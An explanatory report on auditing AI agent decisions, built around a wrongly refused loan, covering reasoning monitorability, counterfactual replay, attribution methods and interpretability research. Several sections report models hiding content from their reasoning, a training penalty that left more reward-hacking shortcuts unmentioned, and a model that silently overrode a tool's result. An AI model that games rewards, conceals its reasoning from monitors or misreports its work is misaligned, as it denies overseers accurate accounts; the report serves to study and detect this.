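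Most of this research is about monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model can be fairly easy to monitor and still be a poor source for explaining a decision to an applicant. A monitor succeeds if it can tell from the text that something is wrong, even if most of the text is irrelevant. A lender that has to state the principal reasons for a refusal needs the text to include all of them and leave out any that had no effect.

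### Harder problems with nothing written down

The argument from hard tasks weakens as models learn to do more without writing. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating each by how long it would take a strong competition student. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working, while the earlier models had solved problems rated at about 6 minutes at most, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings.

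Agent C's task, dividing 1,100 by 2,300 and comparing the result with 40%, is far below either level of difficulty. Competition problems differ from loan files, but a model that can solve them without writing out the steps doesn't need to write out a debt ratio calculation. If it does, the reviewer can't assume that the written steps produced the recommendation. Many administrative decisions also involve a lot of reading and very little calculation.

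OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where the ability comes from. It improves as the base model's perplexity falls, and with some changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For N tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Developers reduce this number in the first stage of training, pretraining, because it makes a model better at nearly everything. They can't easily avoid the side effect, then, without giving up progress they want. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

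OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, and considered it good news. Control improved somewhat with model size, but fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. By November the company had found that reinforcement learning, a part of that later training, can increase control, as can training on text from other models. Both findings could be true if the effect depends on what the later training rewards. Cheng (2026) adds in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, and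 that nobody noticed at its release because no test for it existed yet.

In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the tests don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. However, a vendor can give the same kind of instruction. If the hidden instructions for agent C include "do not discuss internal risk scores", its reasoning may leave out a score that decided the case. A reviewer should read the full instructions in the trace before relying on the reasoning.

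In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the source of the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still does not recommend giving up on written reasoning, because other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

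### How a penalty made shortcuts harder to see

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. Google found an example in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The run involved reward hacking, which means earning credit through a shortcut the task's designers did not intend, such as writing a test's expected answers into the code. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

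Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives the changes over the course of training:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end. The reasoning left out about 46 of those, compared with about 11 at the start. The number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than the drop in suspicious words.

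Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the process that applied the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. It is still one small run, and the size of the effect could differ in a large model. Google cites the case as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

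A lender can't see how its vendor trained a model, but it can ask whether the training rewarded or penalized the reasoning text. If it did, reasoning that never mentions a forbidden factor is poor evidence that the factor didn't affect the output.

### When the provider shows only a summary

A reviewer may not have the original reasoning, because providers can hide it or give customers only a summary. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning about cheating because it lacked full access. A lender that buys the same kind of model through an ordinary contract is unlikely to get more access than AISI did.

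Summarizing the model's reasoning creates another chance for a cause to be left out. If the model mentions the manager's note in 60% of the cases where it matters, and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions, the reviewer will see the note in only 42% of those cases. A summary can also make the reasoning look tidier than it was by omitting a first attempt or a statement of uncertainty about an income figure. The planted-hint test still works on summaries, but it measures the model and the summary together, so a poor result won't show whether the model or the summary left out the hint.

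For each step, the lender should record whether it has the full reasoning, a summary, or neither. If it has neither, it should also record why, because the model may have written no reasoning or the provider may have withheld it. The lender could ask for a contract that gives it the full reasoning in disputed cases, even if it normally receives summaries.

### Faithful reasoning from a wrong figure

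Suppose the lender has agent C's full reasoning, no instruction restricts that reasoning, and repeated tests show that it always includes what influenced the output. For the refused applicant, the reasoning starts from an income of 2,300 and ends with a recommendation to refuse. It is faithful to agent C's inputs, but a reviewer could not learn from it that the applicant earns 3,200, because agent C never received that figure.

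Chaduvula and colleagues warn that reasoning is most likely to diverge from the real causes when tool results, memory or retrieved documents dominate later decisions. In the loan case the decisive input is a number from agent A, so the reviewer also has to read agent A's reasoning, which may not help much. If agent A missed the third payment, of 900, its reasoning might contain "1,500 + 800 = 2,300" but wouldn't mention the omission. A more capable model might return only the total, without writing out the sum.

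Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action, tool output and change of state that followed, and flagging any mismatch between what the agent wrote and what it did. Agent A might have written, "I will add all regular payments." The tool output lists three regular payments, but agent A's total matches the sum of only two. A reviewer who compares these records can find the error without knowing whether the sentence influenced the model.

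## Testing causes by changing inputs and looking inside the model

The memo, its citations and agent C's written reasoning all give the debt ratio as the reason for the refusal, but the model wrote all three. The lender can get a different kind of evidence from a counterfactual test, which involves changing one item in agent C's input, running the agent again and checking whether the recommendation changes.

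### Changing one income figure

For a single model call, the test has four steps:

1. Take the exact input that agent C received from the trace.
2. Copy it and change one item, here the income, from 2,300 to 3,200.
3. Run both versions many times with the same model version and settings.
4. Compare how often each version ends in a recommendation to refuse.

Suppose agent C recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs when the income is 2,300 and in 1 of 20 when it is 3,200. The rates are 90% and 5%, a difference of 85 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 58 to 93). If income had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about three times in 100 million.

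Running each version once would prove very little. If agent C refused half of all applications whatever the income, a single pair of runs would still give a refusal at 2,300 and an approval at 3,200 a quarter of the time. Weaker causes take more runs to detect. If the agent refused 12 times in 20 with the branch manager's note in the file and 8 times in 20 without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in that direction about 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between refusal rates of 60% and 40%, the lender needs about 97 runs of each version.

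The income result shows that income strongly affects agent C's recommendation when the rest of this file stays the same. It also suggests that the original refusal probably depended on the lower income. At 3,200, about one run in 20 still ends in refusal, so at most one of the 18 refusals at 2,300 would have happened anyway. The other 17, or 94%, depended on the lower figure.

The test can't show that 2,300 is wrong, because agent C would behave the same way if the applicant really earned that amount. It also can't show why agent A misread the statements, how the model got from the income to the refusal, or whether something else in the file mattered. It covers one call, so the lender would have to rerun later steps to see how a change affects the whole chain. The two approvals at 2,300 are also worth investigating, since they broke the lender's own limit.

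### What to put in place of the original value

The result depends on the replacement income. An income of 2,700 gives a ratio of 40.7%, which is still over the limit, so the refusal rate would hardly change and a hasty reviewer might conclude that income didn't matter. An income of 2,800 gives a ratio of 39.3%, which is under the limit. By testing a series of incomes, the lender can check whether the recommendation changes near 2,750, as its policy requires. If agent C kept refusing up to 3,000, it would be applying some other standard.

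Deleting the income figure tests something else, because agent C might refuse an incomplete application whatever the applicant earns. As with an altered source, a new figure should be plausible and replace every copy of the old one. The lender also has to update anything calculated from the income, such as the ratio.

### Causes that overlap, and false alarms

Changing one item at a time can miss a real cause. In the earlier example, the applicant's debts and recent default would each lead to refusal, so the lender would have to change both to see any effect. In other cases, two items matter only together. Agent C might accept an applicant with a new job or an irregular income but refuse one with both.

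Testing combinations quickly becomes expensive. With 20 items, 20 runs per version and an assumed price of five cents a run, changing each item separately takes 420 runs, including 20 of the original file, and costs $21. Testing every pair takes another 3,800 runs and costs another $190. Testing every combination would take about 21 million runs and cost just over $1 million.

Testing many items also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 20 items that have no effect gives a 64% chance that at least one will look like a cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of mistake to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed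 to respond to the photographs.

Méloux and colleagues warn that several popular methods for explaining AI models, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against alternatives. The lender can do this by using a stricter significance threshold (0.25% when testing 20 items) and including a change that should have no effect, such as a different file number.

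### SHAP and LIME

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's score among the items in its input, using a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The share of item i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of items, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out item i. The term v(S) is the model's score, such as the probability of refusal, when it receives only the items in S. The last bracket is the change in score from adding item i to S. The weights make φᵢ the average of this change over all possible orders of adding the items to an empty file.

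The average can hide a difference that matters to the applicant. The table compares two lending policies for someone who is over the debt limit and has recently defaulted, using 1 for refusal and 0 for approval.

| | Policy 1: either fact leads to refusal | Policy 2: only both together lead to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact in the file | 0 | 0 |
| Only the debts | 1 | 0 |
| Only the default | 1 | 0 |
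| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one fact from the full file | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP score of each fact | ½ | ½ |

SHAP correctly gives both facts some of the responsibility under policy 1, where removing either one alone doesn't change the decision. But it gives the same scores under policy 2, where clearing the default would get the applicant a loan. A lender therefore can't use SHAP scores alone to tell an applicant what would have changed the decision.

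LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves near the original input, so a coefficient for income calculated from one application may be wrong for another. The result also depends on how the user makes the copies and how close to the original they have to be.

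Both methods suit a credit model with a dozen inputs better than a language model reading a long document. A 3,000-token file has 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets of tokens, so SHAP can only sample a tiny fraction of them. The scores are also hard to read, because the software may split "2,300" into three tokens and score "2", the comma and "300" separately. Grouping the text into larger items helps, but the scores then depend on how it is grouped.

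Chaduvula and colleagues compared how explanation methods perform on single predictions and on agent runs. For single predictions, SHAP and LIME gave stable rankings of the inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). Stability doesn't show that a ranking is faithful, because a method can repeat the same mistake. Across many agent runs, the methods could show which broad types of behavior went with success, but they could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run.

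### Removing passages from the context

For text, a more practical approach is to remove whole sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a way to do this that doesn't require a separate test for every sentence:

1. Split the context, such as the loan file, into sentences.
2. Delete a random set of them, giving each sentence a 50% chance of removal.
3. Calculate how probable the model's original statement is, given what remains.
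4. Repeat with other random sets.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the sentences present.

The formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where p is the probability of the statement, b is a constant, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. If removing a sentence cuts the probability from 90% to 5%, the left side falls from 2.2 to −2.9, so the weight is about 5.1. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence separately would have taken 98.

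Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions and news articles. With 32 removals, it matched or beat the alternatives. One alternative added up the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others. It did nearly as well on one model but poorly on the other, so a vendor's attention heat map isn't dependable evidence of what caused an output. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A lender could use it to check uploaded documents for such instructions.

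The method can also reveal a misreading that a citation check would miss, because the method searches for text that led to a statement, whether or not that text supports it. In the loan case, the statement lines for 1,500 and 800 should score highly for agent A's figure of 2,300. The line for 900 might have a negative score, since 2,300 would be the correct total without it. That score would give a reviewer a reason to ask why agent A left the payment out.

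ContextCite can give misleading scores for agent C's final recommendation, because it keeps the text that the model wrote before the statement being scored. If the memo already contains "47.8%, above the limit of 40%", the model can recommend refusal from those words even after ContextCite removes the income from the file. The income would then get a low score even though it caused the refusal. The lender should score the sentence where the figure first appears, or remove the income and have agent C rewrite the whole memo.

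Newer work mostly tries to reduce the computation these scores require or make them more detailed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes the same fitting procedure for tracing individual tokens. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each source separately, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in for the one under study. Smaller stand-ins produced scores that were less faithful to the original model. If a lender can't get probabilities from its hosted model and runs the test on an open model instead, the scores will describe the open model.

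### Tracing features and circuits

All these tests depend on someone choosing what to change. Looking inside the model can suggest causes that nobody thought of and show how an input led to the output.

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to something recognizable, such as "ends in 91". A circuit is a set of connected components that produces a particular behavior. Researchers often find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into simpler parts. They can then estimate how much each feature contributed to an output and draw the connections as an attribution graph. They can test a connection by changing the activations directly, as van Dort and Heuss did with citations.

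The results can be too complicated to use. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a feature typically combines very many neurons, so a detailed circuit can grow too large to analyze. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even a reviewer who knew what each neuron does would still have to find out which ones affected a particular refusal.

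### Translating internal activity into text

The natural language autoencoder, a method with more readable output, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a text description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Developers train them together, rewarding descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

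In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that both numbers had influenced the final answer but the earlier 491 had the stronger effect. A trace would have shown that the model departed from the tool's result, but not where its own number came from. A lender might have a similar problem if agent C's ratio differed from the one a calculator had returned, and this method might explain why.

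The translations can also be false. They sometimes describe text that isn't in the input, such as the name of a particular king when a passage only mentions his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more reliable. They could check claims about the text against the input, but no such check exists for claims about the model's internal reasoning. They therefore use the translations to form hypotheses, which they test in other ways.

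In one such test, researchers edit the translation, convert it back into an activation and add the difference to the model's activity. When the model was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse. The model produced the new rhyme about half the time, which is evidence that the translation had captured something that affected the output. In another experiment, auditors had to find a hidden motivation that developers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translations and less than 3% without them.

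Reading a whole file this way takes a lot of computation. If each translation takes 300 tokens, a 6,000-token loan file would require 1.8 million tokens of output for a single layer. The J++ lens, which needs less computation, uses one fixed calculation per layer to list the concepts a model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found it more reliable than earlier versions at revealing the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

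According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months, including investigations of what led a model to act as it did. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

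### Access, cost and what each method can support

Internal methods need the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the activations from the run. A developer has both for its own models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get them too, and Anthropic has released trained translators for several such models. A lender that sends files to a hosted model usually has neither, so only the vendor can use these methods.

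| Method | Access needed | Cost | A statement it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one item | The stored input and the same model version | 40 runs in the income example | "At an income of 3,200, agent C would have recommended refusal in about 5% of runs instead of 90%." |
| SHAP or LIME | The same, preferably with a numerical score | Often hundreds of runs or more | "On average, income contributed more to the refusal score than time in the job." |
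| ContextCite | The probability the model gives to a supplied text | 32 or more calculations per statement | "This line of the bank statement did most to make the model write 2,300." |
| Features and circuits | Weights, activations and specialist tools | Expert analysis of each case | "An earlier answer inside the model had more effect than the tool's result." |
| Translation into text | Weights, activations and a trained translator | Hundreds of tokens per activation, after costly training | "The model may have been responding to the manager's note, which we then tested." |

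For the refused applicant, the 40 runs are enough to show that the income figure drove agent C's recommendation. Internal methods are more useful for results the input test doesn't explain, such as the one refusal in 20 at the correct income. If the lender ran an open-weight model and the translations of that run kept mentioning the manager's expectations, the lender could remove the note and measure the refusal rate again. With a hosted model, it would have to either ask the vendor to investigate or run its own tests on the other items in the file.

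## Finding the step that decided the outcome

The 40 runs showed that an income of 2,300 drove agent C's recommendation, but agent C did not produce that figure. To explain the refusal as a whole, the lender has to test the chain of agents and find the step where the run went wrong.

### The earliest correction that changes the result

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that much later work has adopted. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake in a failed run, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it unchanged and let the later steps adjust. If this produces a new run τ′, the mistake is decisive when:

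Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Several mistakes in one run can meet this condition, and the deciding step is the earliest of them. In the loan run, the refusal would have been prevented if agent A had returned 3,200, if agent C had compared the figure with the bank statements, or if the officer had opened them. Agent A's reading came first, so it is the deciding step. *HPFA* (2026), which uses a similar rule, treats later repairable steps as consequences of the earliest one. That is reasonable for explaining where an error came from, but to prevent the next wrong refusal, the lender might do better to add a check before agent C that could also catch mistakes in other figures.

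The definition also depends on what counts as a mistake. *HPFA* accepts any replacement that could lead to success, so even a sound early step may count as a mistake. The loan run would probably have ended well if agent A had first asked the applicant for a payslip, but nobody had told it to. Before looking for the step that went wrong, the lender needs to decide what each agent should have done.

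### Replaying the loan run with one correction

The test extends the single-call comparison to the rest of the chain:

1. Restore the run to the point just before the suspected step, including files, databases and the agents' memory.
2. Replace the step with a corrected one and let the remaining agents continue without further help.
3. Restore the same point again, keep the original step and let the agents continue.
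4. Repeat both versions several times and compare the outcomes.

The version with the original step serves as a placebo, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested agents on simulated office tasks for an online retailer. When failed runs were restarted at random steps with the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. *ReplayRCA* therefore subtracts the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the correction.

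Suppose the officer always follows agent C's memo, and agent C behaves as it did in the earlier test. The results for the loan would be:

| Correction | Approvals with the correction | Approvals with the original step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A returns 3,200 instead of 2,300 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | +85 points |
| Agent C's finished memo gets clearer wording but the same recommendation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

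Correcting agent A reverses the refusal, but correcting agent C's wording does not. In practice, the lender can't repeat the test with the same officer, who would remember the file, so it would have to show the memos to other officers.

The restored run also has to match the original. If agent A saved 2,300 in the loan file as well as sending it to agent C, correcting only the message leaves the wrong figure where agent B can find it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a snapshot may be incomplete even if it looks identical to the original state. They saved 24 states from simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. Runs continued from these snapshots differed from the original in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. Copies restored from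 the same snapshot always agreed, so comparing two replays would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed, and saving it removed every difference.

The experiment used a scripted program instead of a language model, and the final results stayed the same despite the differences. Even so, the experiment gives the lender a good reason to compare uncorrected replays with the original run before drawing conclusions from corrected ones. If an exact match is impossible, the lender can compare how often each outcome occurs.

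### When no single step decides

Suppose agent B also made a mistake and retrieved an old policy with a limit of 30%.

| Income used | Limit used | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 (wrong) | 30% (wrong) | 47.8% | Refusal |
| 3,200 | 30% (wrong) | 34.4% | Refusal |
| 2,300 (wrong) | 40% | 47.8% | Refusal |
| 3,200 | 40% | 34.4% | Approval |

Correcting either mistake alone leaves the refusal in place, as with the applicant's debts and default earlier, so neither mistake is decisive under the definition. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, the formula behind SHAP, which would give each mistake half the responsibility here. The method has been validated only on synthetic examples.

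Two errors can also cancel each other out. If the old policy had a limit of 50%, the ratio of 47.8% would pass and the applicant would get the loan she was entitled to. The definition covers only failed runs, so nobody would look for either mistake. If the lender later corrected the policy but not agent A, it would start refusing applicants like her, and the correction would look like the cause.

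Other runs fail gradually. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure this by restarting an agent many times from different points in a failed run. If V(hₜ) is its chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

They call a failure a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. The loan failure is a cliff. If agent A misreads such statements 5% of the time, and agent C recommends approval 95% of the time when the income is correct and 10% of the time when it is wrong, the chance of approval starts at (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.10), or about 91%. After the misreading, it falls to 10%. That drop of 81 points is 89% of the total loss.

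This measure can miss an error that an agent always makes. If agent A misread these statements every time, the chance of approval would be 10% both before and after the misreading, so the drop would be zero even though correcting the figure would still reverse the refusal.

Restarting from many points also takes a lot of compute. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each curve, and they could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried. Most reviewers will therefore start by reading the trace or having a model read it.

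### Feature scores and checks of the trace

Chaduvula and colleagues compared two ways of explaining failures without rerunning anything. Their first task was ordinary classification, with a model sorting job advertisements into IT and other work. The stable feature rankings mentioned earlier (Spearman rank correlation 0.86) came from a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The correlation was only 0.61 for a small neural network.

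They then studied agents on two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and an agent based on o4-mini completed 28. AssistantBench has web research tasks, and an agent based on GPT-4.1 completed 2 of 33. GPT-5 read each trace without being told the outcome and applied a rubric of six checks, including whether the agent chose suitable tools, recovered from errors and kept a consistent record of the task's state.

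To compare the approaches, the researchers used the six results as features in a simple model that predicted success on the airline tasks, then applied SHAP to the model. SHAP ranked pursuing the user's goal, tracking the state and using tools correctly as the most influential features across all the runs, but it could not explain a particular failure. The rubric can identify a broken rule in a specific trace. In the loan example, it could flag the payment that agent A left out. But the researchers didn't correct the flagged steps and continue the runs, so they haven't shown that the rubric finds the step that decided the outcome.

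On the airline tasks, inconsistent state tracking appeared in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs flagged for it succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others.

These percentages fit 6 successes in 16 flagged runs and 25 in the other 34. The total would be 31 successes, but the paper reports 28 elsewhere. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That is weak evidence because six checks were tested. The pattern was absent on AssistantBench, although two successes are too few to conclude much.

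Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mainly supports correlational conclusions. A difficult task could cause both poor tracking and failure. Longer runs may fail more often and also give an agent more chances to be inconsistent, and GPT-5 may have flagged faults more readily in runs that were visibly going badly. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful airline runs than in failed ones (45% against 32%), though it presumably didn't help the agents succeed. To find out whether poor tracking causes failures, researchers would have to correct the state at the flagged step and compare the result with that of a placebo change.

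### Asking a model to name the step

Another approach is to give a model the whole log and ask which agent and step caused the failure. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested this with Who&When, a dataset they created of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels, partly because several agents often made mistakes in the same run. The best automatic methods at the time named the correct agent in 53.5% of cases and the correct step in 14.2%.

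Accuracy has improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on logs from the same dataset.

| Best result | Short logs, 9 steps on average | Long logs, 29 steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agent | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Correct step | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

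The percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so differences of a few points mean little. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method. A model traces how errors pass between steps and then judges, without replaying the run, which correction would have made it succeed. With the much older GPT-4o, this method reached similar step accuracy, 50.0% on short logs and 32.8% on long ones.

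All these figures measure agreement with labels from experts, who also did not replay the runs. Shen and colleagues restarted an agent to check labels chosen this way. They asked four OpenAI models to find the first mistake in each of 47 failed coding runs. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps the models chose, and only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where it dropped most. GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

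This doesn't prove that most labels were wrong. Some may mark habitual errors, which cause no drop on this measure, and two-thirds of the labels concerned failures by erosion, where no single step accounts for most of the loss. But in an offline comparison, restarting at a model's label lowered expected success from 44% by 3 to 8 points, while restarting at the point chosen from the measurements raised it to 57%.

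Canale and Soulis test whether a model's diagnosis repairs the run, which avoids the need for labels. They gave 13 models the full records of 62 failed runs and let each model propose one replacement action per run. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model.

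In one case, an agent had issued refunds for late deliveries but failed because of its email to the customer. Several models replaced the email, and 5 of 5 continuations succeeded for each, compared with 1 of 5 for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, while 3 of 5 did with the original refund. A lender should therefore use replay to test a model's answer about which step decided the outcome. Even when a repair succeeds, the original mistake may have happened earlier, as it would have if agent C caught agent A's misreading.

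### Which agent introduced a citation error

Reviewers can sometimes locate an error by comparing each agent's output with what that agent received. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* for systems that search the web and write reports with citations. In these systems, searcher and researcher agents pass notes to an orchestrator, which assembles the report.

The method starts with a faulty sentence in the final report and uses GPT-5 mini to look for four kinds of error by the agent that wrote it:

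- **Hallucination:** the agent's inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the support comes from material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the agent dropped the citations it received.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept only some of the citations it needed.

If the agent made none of these errors, the method repeats the test on the agent that supplied the supporting text. In the loan case, agent C's income figure matches its input, so the method would test agent A next. The full bank statements contradict agent A's figure.

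To check the method, two people independently labeled each of 50 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The method matched the final label 76% of the time.

| System | Errors in the final report traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% |

In AI-Q, the researcher was less accurate than the orchestrator, making mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences compared with 30.9%. Many of the researcher's errors may never have reached the report. The search also works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if both agents mishandled the same claim, it attributes the error to the orchestrator. Choosing the earliest mistake instead would probably change the share of errors attributed to each agent.

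Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to about 70%, as did giving it the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. The standard errors were between 3 and 4 points, so the improvement is uncertain. The method helps a reviewer find where an error entered, but checking whether the error changed a decision still takes a replay.

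### How far to trust a "verified" label

The software that assigns rubric flags and similar labels can be wrong. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited such labels using agents that solved arithmetic problems with a calculator. They made the calculator return a wrong result in about 15% of calls. An automatic detector labeled an agent as having verified its work if the agent repeated an earlier calculation.

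A human reviewer agreed with the detector on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%. That looks good until one considers how rare verification was:

| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: verified | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: not verified | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

A detector that always answered "not verified" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time while detecting nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

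κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

The totals give a chance agreement of (16/81 × 6/81) + (65/81 × 75/81) ≈ 0.758, so kappa is (0.827 − 0.758) ÷ (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers usually call 0.29 "fair". The detector that always answered "not verified" would score 0. For comparison, the two annotators in the citation study had a kappa of 0.71.

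The reviewer had chosen the traces and could see the automatic labels, so Adeniji and colleagues also gave 40 random traces to two people who could not see the labels. The annotators' kappas with the detector were 0.28 and −0.18, and their kappa with each other was only 0.29, though all of them agreed perfectly on whether the final answer was correct. Better software alone won't solve the low agreement on verification, because people also disagree about what counts as verification.

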